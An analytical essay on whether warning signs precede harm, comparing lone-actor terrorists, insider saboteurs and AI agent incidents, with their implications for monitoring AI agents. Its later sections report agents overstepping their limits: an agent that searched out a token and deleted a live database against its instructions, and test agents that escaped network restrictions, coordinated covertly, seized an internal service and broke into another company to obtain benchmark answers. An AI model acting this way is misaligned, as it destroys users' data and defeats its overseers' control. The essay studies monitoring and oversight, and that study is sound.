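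In both cases there were signs that the man might be dangerous, but such signs don't show when someone is about to act. Police can't watch everyone who worries a teacher, and an attacker who uses a kitchen knife may take no later step that would let them know when to intervene.

Schuurman and colleagues classed 11% of their cases as spontaneous, for instance because the attacker happened to see a suitable target. Lindekilde and colleagues expected to find spontaneous attacks mainly among the volatile group, but none of its ten members had attacked spontaneously, whereas about a tenth of the autonomous attackers had. Knowing that someone is impulsive or a committed activist may therefore not be enough to tell whether they would plan an attack.

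The FBI's figures can't show how common spontaneous shootings are, because Silver and colleagues excluded shootings that seemed to be reactions to the situation, such as fights that escalated. Among the cases they kept, four shooters planned and prepared in less than 24 hours. All four had previously done something that worried another person, and three had an identifiable grievance. Silver and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a quick attack comes without warning signs. However, a grievance or worrying behavior doesn't show which day someone will attack.

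Definitions can also lead researchers to leave out spontaneous attacks. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* says that terrorist attacks are "not impulsive" and are virtually always the end of a pathway towards violence. But it treats terrorism as a kind of targeted violence, which it defines as intended and purposeful. Under that definition, a researcher might not count a sudden attack as terrorism.

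The samples leave out places where short preparation may be more common. Schuurman and colleagues covered only Europe and North America, though they mention that lone attackers increasingly use vehicles, especially in Israel. Individuals with knives and cars carried out a wave of attacks in Israel and the West Bank in 2015 and 2016. If some of those attackers decided within hours, the figures from Europe and North America would overstate how much warning such attacks give.

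The main datasets also contain no attacks after 2015. After an attack in Kraków in November 2026, Witczak (2026) interviewed the terrorism researcher Katarzyna Maniszewska for *Przemoc na sterydach*, an article in the Polish magazine Polityka. According to the headline, the new attackers radicalise within a few weeks. A headline is weak evidence, but if this one is right, averages measured in years are a poor guide to current attackers.

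Leakage can also come too late to be useful. Robert Bowers, who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, often posted on the social network Gab but avoided stating any violent intention. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the only post that counted as leakage appeared one minute before the attack. A dataset that records leakage as "yes" or "no" would group him with someone who had told friends about a planned attack a year in advance.

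Bowers posted less in the week before the attack and nothing on the previous day. Researchers who study terrorist groups have suggested that a lull like this might be a final warning sign. In 47% of their cases, Schuurman and colleagues found no sign of such a lull between the end of preparation and the attack. For the rest, either they had no information or police had made an arrest before the attacker was ready.

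### From friends and relatives to the police

All these figures describe what somebody knew, usually someone other than a police officer. Silver and colleagues examined how people reacted when an active shooter's behaviour worried them. In 83% of cases someone spoke to the shooter about it, in 54% someone noticed and did nothing, and in 41% someone reported it to the police. However, no bystander reported leakage to the police, perhaps because people feared overreacting or didn't know what the police would do.

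The shooters leaked their intentions in 56% of cases, so someone a shooter would have confided in has some reason for reassurance if they hear nothing. But bystanders reported none of these disclosures to the police, so the lack of a report was no evidence that a shooter hadn't told anyone.

Ellis and Pantucci found that religiously inspired attackers made 45% of their leaks to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers, who leaked more online. Police who focused on social media would therefore miss many disclosures made only to a relative.

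They also found that, leaving out those identified during or immediately after an attack, the police discovered 40% of right-wing attackers partly by chance, for example while investigating another offence or because a bomb went off by accident. For religiously inspired attackers, 88% of interventions resulted from intelligence work. Right-wing attackers had leaked their intentions about as often as religiously inspired ones, so the authorities may have been paying them less attention.

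Schuurman and colleagues also found fewer warnings at each stage. 86% of the attackers told someone about their beliefs, but the authorities suspected only 27% of them of involvement in terrorism while they were planning or preparing their attacks. About half came into contact with the authorities during that time, but often for unrelated crimes.

### Hindsight and selection

Researchers who study an attacker's past already know that an attack followed. Silver and colleagues counted an average of 4.7 worrying behaviours per shooter, but some were as mundane as having more than the usual amount of conflict with a supervisor. They acknowledge that such behaviour may seem troubling only after an attack. Hindsight also affects witnesses. Someone who learns that a colleague has killed people may remember an angry joke as a threat, and a researcher may then record it as leakage.

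A study's choice of cases can raise or lower the rate of leakage it finds. Suppose that 100 people plan attacks and 70 of them tell someone. Reports from friends lead the police to stop 30 of the people who told someone. The remaining 70 planners, including 40 who told someone, carry out their attacks. The true rate of leakage is 70%, but a study of completed attacks would find a rate of 57%, and a study of foiled plots would find 100%.

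The FBI's active shooter study covers only completed attacks, so it may understate how often would-be shooters leak their intentions. Studies of foiled plots have the opposite problem because they leave out the attacks that nobody prevented. For example, Schuurman and colleagues cite a finding that the police or the public first discovered more than 80% of the foiled terrorist attacks on American targets between 1999 and 2009, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all plots that were discovered.

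Foiled plots also tend to be long ones, because longer preparation gives police more time to discover them. Someone who attacks within hours of deciding to will rarely be arrested beforehand. About a quarter of the people in Schuurman and colleagues' sample never attacked, because police arrested them at an advanced stage of preparation. Including these people raises the average preparation time, and some of them might have given up if nobody had intervened, but excluding them would ignore plots that were stopped thanks to warning signs.

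### How much an expression of violent intent reveals

To use leakage as a warning sign, the police would also need to know how often harmless people say the same things. Few researchers have checked. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of research on violent extremism that found only six studies with control groups. Clemmow and her colleagues used an online panel to survey 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in the United Kingdom, the United States and Western Europe, and compared the answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists.

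Terrorists were more likely than the public to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder and contact with extremists. The public reported more of some other supposed risk factors, such as financial problems and difficult relationships. No single factor predicted terrorism. Of the 706 people the researchers asked directly, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. In the whole sample, 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence.

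The survey can't give exact rates for the whole population, since people who join online panels aren't typical and may not admit to threatening anyone. Clemmow and colleagues also tried an indirect way of asking, meant to encourage honest answers, but it produced impossible negative percentages for many questions.

Leakage would still be hard to use as an alarm. Suppose that 50 people in a country of 50 million adults are planning attacks. If a third of them say that they want to commit one, as in Schuurman and colleagues' sample, that is about 17 people. If 12.8% of everyone else has expressed a desire to hurt others, that is 6.4 million. Only about one in 380,000 of the people who attract attention would be planning an attack. Police could narrow the search to talk of an attack, but they would still need an extremely low false alarm rate.

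By the same figures, the absence of such statements lowers the risk from one in a million to about one in 1.3 million. Looking for a more specific sign doesn't help much, because only 26% of the attackers disclosed a specific intention. Even if no harmless person ever did so, silence would reduce the odds by only about a quarter.

The absence of a warning sign is most reassuring for the broadest sign, talk of extremist convictions. In the survey, 4.3% of the public reported extremist views. If 86% of attackers and 4.3% of other people express such views, hearing none cuts the odds of an attack by about 85%, but only for a listener close enough to have heard them. If the figure for attackers is instead Ellis and Pantucci's 46%, the reduction is only about 44%. Neither figure would be a good guide to the risk from someone with a personal grievance and no ideology. Silver and colleagues found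 that 65% of active shooters had made no threat to a target, and caution that the absence of a direct threat "should not be falsely reassuring" if there are other reasons for concern.

The attackers who stay silent may also do more harm. Schuurman and colleagues name Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and the American bomber Ted Kaczynski as attackers who took care to keep their plans secret. Both are exceptional cases, but a few such attackers can account for much of the damage. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, 80 leak their intentions and would each kill two people, while 20 stay silent and would each kill 20. Stopping all 80 who leaked would prevent 160 of the 560 deaths, less than a third.

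None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often a monitor would detect warning signs from an AI agent. Schuurman and colleagues attribute much of what attackers give away to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy, and there is no particular reason to expect these traits to be as common in AI agents as in people. The closest equivalent to leakage is an agent's written reasoning, which a developer can read in full and test under controlled conditions. Police have never had such access to a person's reasoning, but an agent may not write down what it is about to do.

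## What insider cases show about signs before sabotage and leaks

Employers can watch for warning signs more closely than the police can, because they decide whom to hire, see their staff most days, and have computer records of much of what people do at work. Insiders also resemble AI agents more than lone attackers do, because they have access before any wish to do harm appears.

### The critical path

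The best-known account of how a trusted employee comes to do harm is the "critical path", which the psychologist Eric Shaw developed with several colleagues. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set it out for American counterintelligence staff in 2015. It has five steps:

1. Predispositions are what people bring to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, difficulty getting along with others, a record of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Shaw and Sellers cite a count in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had trouble with alcohol.
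2. Stressors are events that put pressure on these weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, an army employee convicted of espionage, did most of his spying in the three years between his wife's cancer diagnosis and her death.
3. Concerning behaviour is conduct that managers or colleagues can see. The spy Jonathan Pollard threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about having been kidnapped.
4. A poor organisational response ignores the problem or makes it worse. A company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he attacked its computers. He said that the security staff had humiliated him.
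5. The hostile act follows, usually after some planning, such as research, rehearsal or finding helpers.

The risk grows as these factors accumulate, in roughly this order. Few people with the predispositions ever harm their employer, and a good manager can prevent someone from doing so.

Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave a huge store of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, had a troubled childhood and long-standing contacts among hackers. The army reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility, and later demoted her and planned to discharge her. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified files. Her superiors had seen that she might be dangerous, but they prepared for violence rather than a leak.

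The most important claim for monitoring is Shaw and Sellers' statement about the last step, that a hostile act "seldom occurs without planning and a variety of preparations", and that with so many activities involved, someone will notice some of them. If that were true of every insider, actions that need little preparation would be a minor problem.

### How often saboteurs gave signs

In 2005, Shaw and another colleague, Lynn Fischer, studied ten cases of espionage or sabotage. According to Greitzer (2022), they found social or organisational precursors in eight of the ten that the employer could have addressed before the attack. Even if the cases were a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Such a precursor may also be only a grievance, which doesn't show that an attack is coming.

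Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) distinguish between kinds of sign in a larger study, *Insider Threat Study*, conducted for the Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, using investigators' reports, court records and interviews to trace each one from the damage back to when the insider first had the idea.

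| What happened before the sabotage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The insider's behaviour was worrying or inappropriate, and someone noticed | 80% |
| The insider made plans to harm the organisation | 62% |
| The insider told others of negative feelings, a grievance or an interest in causing harm | 58% |
| The insider prepared outwardly, for instance by stealing backup copies | 47% |
| The planning was noticeable | 37% |
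| Other people knew of the insider's plans, intentions or activities | 31% |
| The insider made a direct threat | 20% |

The 80% figure best supports the critical path, but it includes lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor work. An employer could have noticed signs of planning in only 37% of cases, so noticing none should reduce the odds of sabotage by at most 37%.

The broader sign could be more or less informative than this, depending on how many harmless employees show it. Keeney and colleagues studied only saboteurs, so their data don't include that number. If 40% of ordinary employees also worried someone at some point, an employee who never worried anyone would have a third of the average odds of becoming a saboteur, and one who did would have twice the average odds. If one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, doubling the odds raises the risk to only one in 5,000, which would hardly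 justify treating someone as a suspect.

Most of the organisations learned of the sabotage from the damage. An irregularity in their data or systems alerted them in 63% of cases and a system failure in 42%; some cases involved both. In 71% of cases, the sabotage was noticed by people who were not security staff, many of them customers.

Only 43% of the insiders still had authorised access when they attacked. Many of the others had left their jobs and had to get back in, for example with a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created. A monitor could in principle detect this preparation, but it would have been difficult. In 92% of the cases where insiders used a compromised account, there had been no earlier suspicious activity on it.

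Some insiders needed no such steps. After a demotion, the lead developer of an important program wiped his work laptop, which held the organisation's only copy of the source code. He had first made sure that no other copy existed, which an attentive manager might have questioned. A graphic artist altered his company's website the same day the company told him it planned to suspend him. Keeney and colleagues don't report signs separately for insiders who still had access, so their figures don't show whether those insiders gave less warning.

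*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) later studied 30 sabotage cases in more depth and found more signs. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the cases. In 87%, the insider had taken technical steps that the organisation failed to detect, such as downloading hacking tools or setting up hidden accounts.

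The higher figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. They started from the 49 and kept the 30 with enough information for their analysis. If both studies counted worrying behaviour the same way, it appeared in about 39 of the 49 cases and 29 of the 30, so it appeared in only about 10 of the 19 they dropped. Those insiders may have given fewer signs, or their signs may have gone unrecorded. Moore and colleagues warn that their findings can't be generalised with any confidence.

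If the steps counted in the 87% were suspicious when the insiders took them, a better monitor could have caught them. Downloading hacking tools probably was suspicious. But the list also includes failing to document software or make backups, which many harmless employees do, and which may look suspicious only after an attack.

### Describing past cases and predicting new ones

The US Defense Department considered using the critical path to screen applicants. Its personnel security research centre, which had published some of Shaw's earlier work, reviewed the evidence in 2019 and was not persuaded. In the preface to the review, the centre's director calls the model "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model", which limits how useful it is to policymakers.

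Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* that few studies of insiders contain any psychological data, and those that do often rely on assessments made after the event. Much of the other research consists of individual case studies. They accept that solid evidence links predispositions to insider attacks, but they consider it premature to screen every applicant because testing is expensive, applicants have a strong reason to misrepresent themselves, and a person's risk changes after they are hired. All nine experts they interviewed favoured screening more applicants, though not every applicant.

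Hindsight is a problem here, as in studies of lone attackers. Most adults have had a bereavement, a bad job review or money trouble, so a researcher who looks into a spy's life will usually find a stressor. To learn whether stressors predict spying, researchers would have to look just as closely at colleagues who never spied.

The model's developers had already conceded much of this. In *Insider Risk Evaluation and Audit*, Shaw, Fischer and Rose (2009) wrote that, without controlled research, they didn't know whether people with all the risk indicators were significantly more dangerous than people with few or none. They thought the problem was serious enough to justify using the best data available, but recommended using it to guide policies and investigations, not to label individuals. Shaw and Sellers say that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". They suggest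 using the critical path to detect general risk and more specialised scales for particular dangers such as violence.

In a later account, Shaw defends the model as a "useful heuristic" that he never meant to be the definitive method. He says it offers a narrative that practitioners recognise, produces hypotheses that researchers can test, and encourages security staff to consider the whole person. He also describes software that scores individual cases and distinguishes higher from lower risk, so the developers want the model to assess risk as well.

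These replies are reasonable if an employer uses the model to decide who needs help or whose access to review. They offer less support to an employer who wants to be reassured by an absence of signs. Shaw and colleagues assume that insider acts "do not occur suddenly". The research they cite for this is also based on past cases in which investigators looked for earlier signs, so it can't include insiders who were never caught.

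Since 2015, Shaw has also widened the model to cover stress from mergers and leadership changes, and stress that affects whole communities, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. These additions may help explain why a whole workforce becomes riskier. But an event that affects everyone can't by itself show which employee is dangerous, and harmless people have more ways to match a longer list of signs.

Experts seem to give some signs more weight than others. Greitzer describes research in which specialists ranked 57 invented cases by how threatening they seemed. The number of signs in each case explained only 26% of the variation in their rankings, while a statistical model that gave some signs more weight explained 53%. Two cases whose signs had nearly the same total severity ranked 14th and 47th most threatening. The first involved failed attempts to use privileges the employee didn't have, and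 the second involved only unpleasant character traits. This suggests that the specialists gave extra weight to actions, but because the cases were invented, the research measures only what experts believe.

### Three fast cases

Warning signs about a person, such as a drinking problem, seldom show when that person will act. Three well-known cases show who could see these early signs and who could see the immediate signs of the act itself. The cases are extreme, so they can't show how common fast insider acts are.

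On 2 November 2017, US President Donald Trump's personal Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said that a customer support worker had deactivated the account on their last day at work. The worker, a contractor, later told the news site TechCrunch that it had been a mistake. He said that someone had reported the account near the end of his final shift, and that he had started the deactivation without expecting it to go through.

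No early sign about this worker has become public. If his story is true, he had no plan, so there may have been no early sign. His managers knew it was his last day, but most people leave their jobs without incident. The only immediate sign was the deactivation itself, which Twitter's software could register before it took effect. Other people found out when the account vanished. The harm was small because Twitter could restore the account.

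The second case did far more damage. According to a US federal indictment, a company that hosted data for government agencies dismissed twin brothers during a video call on the afternoon of 18 February 2025. The company had cut off one brother's access but not the other's. Prosecutors say the brother who still had access began deleting databases less than ten minutes after the dismissal and deleted about 96 within roughly an hour. The deleted data included investigative files and records of freedom of information requests. About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs.

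The brothers had shown plenty of early warning signs. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included breaking into State Department computers, which anyone could have found in court records. Bloomberg reported that the company dismissed them after learning of these convictions. The indictment alleges that on 1 February one brother looked up the password of a member of the public in a company database and gave it to the other. The company could have found this in its logs, but the lookup wasn't preparation for deleting anything.

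The immediate signs appeared only after the dismissal, and only in the company's systems. Prosecutors say the brother blocked other users from changing databases before he deleted them, which would have given a monitor very little time to act. The first deletion was a better warning, because about 95 databases were still intact. If he deleted them at a steady pace, an automatic alert and a response within ten minutes would have saved about 80 of them, while a response after an hour would have saved almost none.

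The company could tell when the risk would rise without knowing anyone's intentions, because it chose when the dismissal would happen. Keeney and colleagues found that a particular event or series of events had triggered 92% of the sabotage they studied, usually a work event such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. In 26% of their cases, former staff could attack because nobody had disabled their access.

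Closing accounts on time would not stop every saboteur. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against the computer systems of critical infrastructure. Keeney and colleagues found a much lower share, roughly a third of all cases. In their sample, 59% of the insiders had left their employer, and about half of those had been fired or laid off.

The third case is the Germanwings crash of 2015. French investigators found that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had suffered from depression in 2008 and 2009, and that from December 2014 he consulted several doctors about new symptoms. Two weeks before the crash, one of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors also signed him off work, but he didn't give Germanwings all the medical certificates.

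The early signs were serious, but the people who saw them could not take Lubitz off the schedule. His doctors knew that he was ill, but none of them told the aviation authorities. The investigators noted that Germany had no clear rules on when a danger to the public outweighs a patient's privacy. The airline group knew about his earlier depression, because he had told its flying school about it when he returned to training in 2009, but it did not know about the recent illness.

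The immediate signs reached different people. The flight recorder registered his rehearsal that morning, but nobody reads a flight recorder during a flight. When he began the final descent, air traffic controllers noticed within a few minutes and called the aircraft repeatedly, and the captain tried to get back into the cockpit. The descent took about ten minutes, far longer than an AI agent needs to delete a database. The time was useless because Lubitz had locked the door from the inside, so nobody who recognised the danger could act on it. (Many airlines then introduced a rule that two people must always be in the cockpit.)

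In this case, the response time in the timing formula was effectively infinite. Monitoring an AI agent would be just as ineffective if the alerts went to an engineer with no authority to suspend it.

The critical path fits Lubitz's illness and the brothers' record but is of little use in the Twitter case. Even in the first two cases, an employer could use the signs only if someone who controlled access learned of them.

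### What carries over to AI agents

Pistillo and colleagues class AI models as insider risks and argue that governments should extend their insider risk programmes to them. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues think the risk from models could therefore be higher than the risk from people, for whom programmes already exist.

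They call the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable". That is a fair description of the damage, since a deleted database is gone whether a person or an AI agent deleted it. It is less accurate for the warning signs, many of which have no direct equivalent in an AI agent.

| Step on the critical path | What an employer might see in a person | Closest equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
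| Predispositions | Past convictions, drinking, hostile contacts | Tendencies that appear in repeated tests |
| Stressors | Debt, bereavement, a bad review | Conflicting instructions, obstacles, news of a replacement |
| Concerning behaviour | Lateness, arguments, security violations | Earlier actions outside its instructions |
| Poor organisational response | Ignored reports, a badly handled dismissal | Ignored alerts, permissions left in place |
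| Hostile act | Often planned, sometimes sudden | Possibly a single command |

Agents have no bank accounts, marriages or medical records, so a background check would cover much less for an agent than for an employee. Most of the behaviour counted in the sabotage study's 80% figure, such as coming in late or quarrelling at lunch, would also be missing.

Testing makes up for part of this loss. A developer can put a model through a thousand versions of the scene, with simulated permissions in place of real ones, whereas an employer can't repeatedly dismiss the same person to see how they react. If the model deletes the records in an average of one run out of 1,000, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests in conditions that match each intended use. A model that behaves well as a coding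 assistant may behave differently when it handles military files. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it, much as some job applicants misrepresent themselves.

Pressure also affects an agent differently. Dolce's troubles lasted for years, and someone close to him could have noticed the change. An agent may meet an obstacle and react to it within the same task, without first seeming troubled. However, operators often know when an agent's situation is about to change, as the brothers' employer did. They decide when to grant a permission, install a new version or tell an agent that it will be replaced. They can check its access at those moments even if they have noticed nothing odd.

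AI agents are easier to observe than people while they work. A person can copy a document by hand or make plans over dinner, and Lubitz's most important conversations took place in doctors' surgeries. An agent acts only through its tools, so an operator who controls those tools can log every action. The log often includes the agent's written reasoning too, but even a complete log won't contain warning signs if the agent leaves none.

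A clerk's dishonesty reveals little about other clerks, but thousands of copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A violation by one copy is therefore a reason to examine them all, and with so many at work, some may fail early enough to warn people about the rest. But a fault in a new version reaches every copy at once, so a company that installs a faulty model may have thousands of dangerous accounts open, compared with the one left open by the company that dismissed the brothers.

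The organisation's response is the step that carries over most directly to AI agents. The army took away Manning's weapon but left her access in place. A company could make the same mistake by adding a warning to an agent's instructions after a violation while leaving its permissions unchanged. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and to set procedures for containing it and withdrawing its permissions promptly. Shaw and Sellers warn that a clumsy investigation of an employee can provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent, but an operator can suspend an agent before it has a chance to react.

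Besides testing, Pistillo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring that promptly blocks misaligned actions, and control measures for models that get past both testing and monitoring. Blocking is essential when an agent already has the permissions it needs to do harm. A programme copied from those for human insiders might instead focus on finding agents "on the path" to harm, a phrase Pistillo and colleagues quote from existing guidance for those programmes. An agent that deletes a database because of a misunderstanding may never be on such a path.

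Data on agents are scarce, and figures from human cases can't replace them. Keeney and colleagues found noticeable planning in 37% of cases, but more than half of the saboteurs they studied no longer had authorised access, and many had to find a way back in. An agent with permission to delete records doesn't need to do that, so noticeable planning could well be less common among such agents.

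## AI agent incidents with and without earlier signs

Public accounts of harm by AI agents are few and vary in detail, but some describe what the agent did beforehand. Several agents have deleted data in the middle of routine work, with little or no visible sign of anything unusual beforehand. By contrast, agents at OpenAI misbehaved on and off for nine weeks before they broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI's staff noticed some of the misbehavior.

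News reports of the fast cases usually give how long the deletion took, not the lead time between the first warning sign and the deletion. A deletion's duration doesn't show how much warning came before it, since a deletion that takes a second may follow an hour of odd behaviour.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

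The next day, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an access token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Then it sent one request to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, and the volume was deleted in nine seconds.

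The agent's search for the token could have stood out as a warning sign. It closely resembles the password search that triggered the alert in the software company example, and it would count as unauthorised resource acquisition on the Institute for Security and Technology's list of indicators. But the agent was dealing with a credential problem at the time, so a monitor might have assumed that its interest in credentials was part of the job.

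An engineer who saw an alert might also have underestimated it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data. An engineer who didn't know this either would have expected, at worst, trouble with a domain.

Railway, the hosting company, had even less evidence of a problem. According to the company's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the request carried a valid token, and Railway's system treated it like a request from any customer's automated script. The only suspicious step happened on the customer's machine, where Railway couldn't see it.

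Neither account gives the time between the search for the token and the request, so the lead time is unknown. It probably didn't include the nine seconds, because Railway carried out such requests immediately and offered no way to undo them. The last chance to prevent the deletion therefore came before the agent sent the request.

The same deletion would have been much slower through Railway's website, where customers had 48 hours to change their minds. There, the agent's request would itself have been a warning sign, with a lead time of two days. Whether a command is a precursor or the harm can therefore depend on how the system that receives it works. (Railway has since added the same delay for requests from software.)

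The two accounts differ on the damage. Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that the newest usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab, writing later, reports that Railway recovered the database and that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Each account may accurately reflect what its writer knew at the time. The permanent loss was small, but only because Railway kept copies its customer didn't know about.

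When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. News coverage emphasized this "confession", but an explanation given afterwards is not a record of the model's reasoning before the deletion, which would be better evidence. If the agent wrote down its plan to delete a volume, a monitor that read the plan in time could have raised an alert, because the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

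Crane also lists earlier failures involving Cursor. In December 2025, for example, a user told the agent not to run anything, and it acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Such reports are a reason to be careful with a product, but PocketOS couldn't have predicted from them that its own agent would delete something on a particular Friday afternoon. The December case also shows that a quick human response doesn't help if the agent keeps going.

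### 48,218 files

The second case gave even less warning. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the report as an allegation.

The fullest retelling is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), whose title means "I broke something". The developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of the 11 jobs went well.

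In the last job, the agent had to clear out an old test environment and rebuild it. The old environment included 614 folders that were really links to the developer's working files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook these links for ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files when it was supposed to delete about 7,300. It also destroyed much of the project's saved history, so the developer could still see the names of thousands of files but couldn't restore their contents.

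Nothing in this account would have looked like a warning sign. The agent had permission to delete files and a good reason to do so. It didn't search for a password or seek more access, and the agent itself told the developer about the damage. A monitor that read its reasoning would presumably have found a plan to clear out a test folder.

According to the French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus*, the agent had written the clean-up script itself, and the script didn't recognise the links. A careful reviewer who knew about the links might have spotted this error before the deletion by checking the proposed action, as in the tests by Felicia and colleagues. Looking for signs of trouble in the agent's earlier conduct would not have revealed it.

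The 103 seconds also gave more opportunity to limit the damage than the nine seconds at PocketOS, because the script deleted files one after another, while a single request at PocketOS removed the whole volume. At a steady pace, the script would have deleted about 540 files a second and passed the expected 7,300 after about 14 seconds. Software that counted deletions and stopped the script at that point would have prevented the remaining 89 seconds of deletions, saving about 86% of the files. A person who first had to read and understand an alert might have saved none.

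Other reports describe similar mistakes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary copy and erased it while trying to undo an earlier error. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, reports that a user asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache, but misplaced quotation marks in a command caused a much larger deletion. The agent's safety restrictions then prevented it from stopping the damage.

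In each of these cases, the user had asked for work that normally involves deleting or copying files. A monitor that raised an alert whenever an agent began to clear a cache or make a backup would have caught these incidents, but it would also have interrupted a lot of harmless work.

### The Swedish television season

A third widely reported deletion probably shouldn't be grouped with the others. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, a few weeks before its premiere. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server.

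Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes the programme director of the broadcaster, TV4, as saying that no AI agent had "acted independently" and that the cause was human. Landymore pointed out that this didn't rule out some involvement of AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found that someone deleted the season by mistake, that a backup failed, and that AI played no part.

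TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, and neither article describes what happened on the server before the deletion. But the only investigation found no AI agent, so the case is not evidence about how much warning AI agents give. The damage was limited here too, because the raw footage survived and editors could recut the season. The premiere still moved to 2027.

The episode shows that a list of AI incidents can miss real ones and include false ones. Journalists may never hear about an agent's mistake if the company quietly restores a backup, and they may blame an agent for a person's mistake.

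### Nine weeks of signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that they were taking. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

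This action took more than a little preparation, because the agents began in a restricted environment without open internet access and had to get out of it before they could reach Hugging Face. The following dates come from the detailed timeline in a technical report that OpenAI published later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run couldn't reach files it needed and tried, without success, to get around its network restrictions | No response reported |
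| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service | No response reported |
| Around 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team observed some of the messages and internet use |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy activity brought down the internal service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, withdrew credentials and blocked the known routes |
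| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI didn't know |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about other activity by agents inside OpenAI | Began the investigation that uncovered the link the next day |

The intrusion began 64 days after 8 May and 14 days after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI could respond quickly when it chose to, since it took the internal service offline on 5 July, the same day as a second alert. If it had needed a whole day to stop the run after the first alert, it would still have done so 13 days before the intrusion began.

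This should have been an easy case under the timing formula, because the harm needed preparation, the preparation left signs, and there was plenty of time. The third assumption behind precursor-based monitoring, that someone reads the signs correctly, did not hold.

The knowledge was also scattered. One team had seen the messages in May, and the responders in June had worked out that agents were using the internal service to communicate and to move through the network. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

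The events in the table may have looked less alarming at the time than they do in hindsight. ExploitGym measures how well a model can exploit security flaws, so a hacking alert that staff traced to it had an innocent explanation and was weak evidence of a threat. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts weren't followed by an incident, so readers can't tell how unusual the one on 27 June was.

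The signs also came from different agents. The one that misbehaved on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet as part of its training, a task unrelated to ExploitGym. Its conduct was a sign of how OpenAI's models tended to behave when a task seemed impossible, not of a plan to attack Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage in July had been trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. Axios reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by such methods, which may have strengthened the habit.

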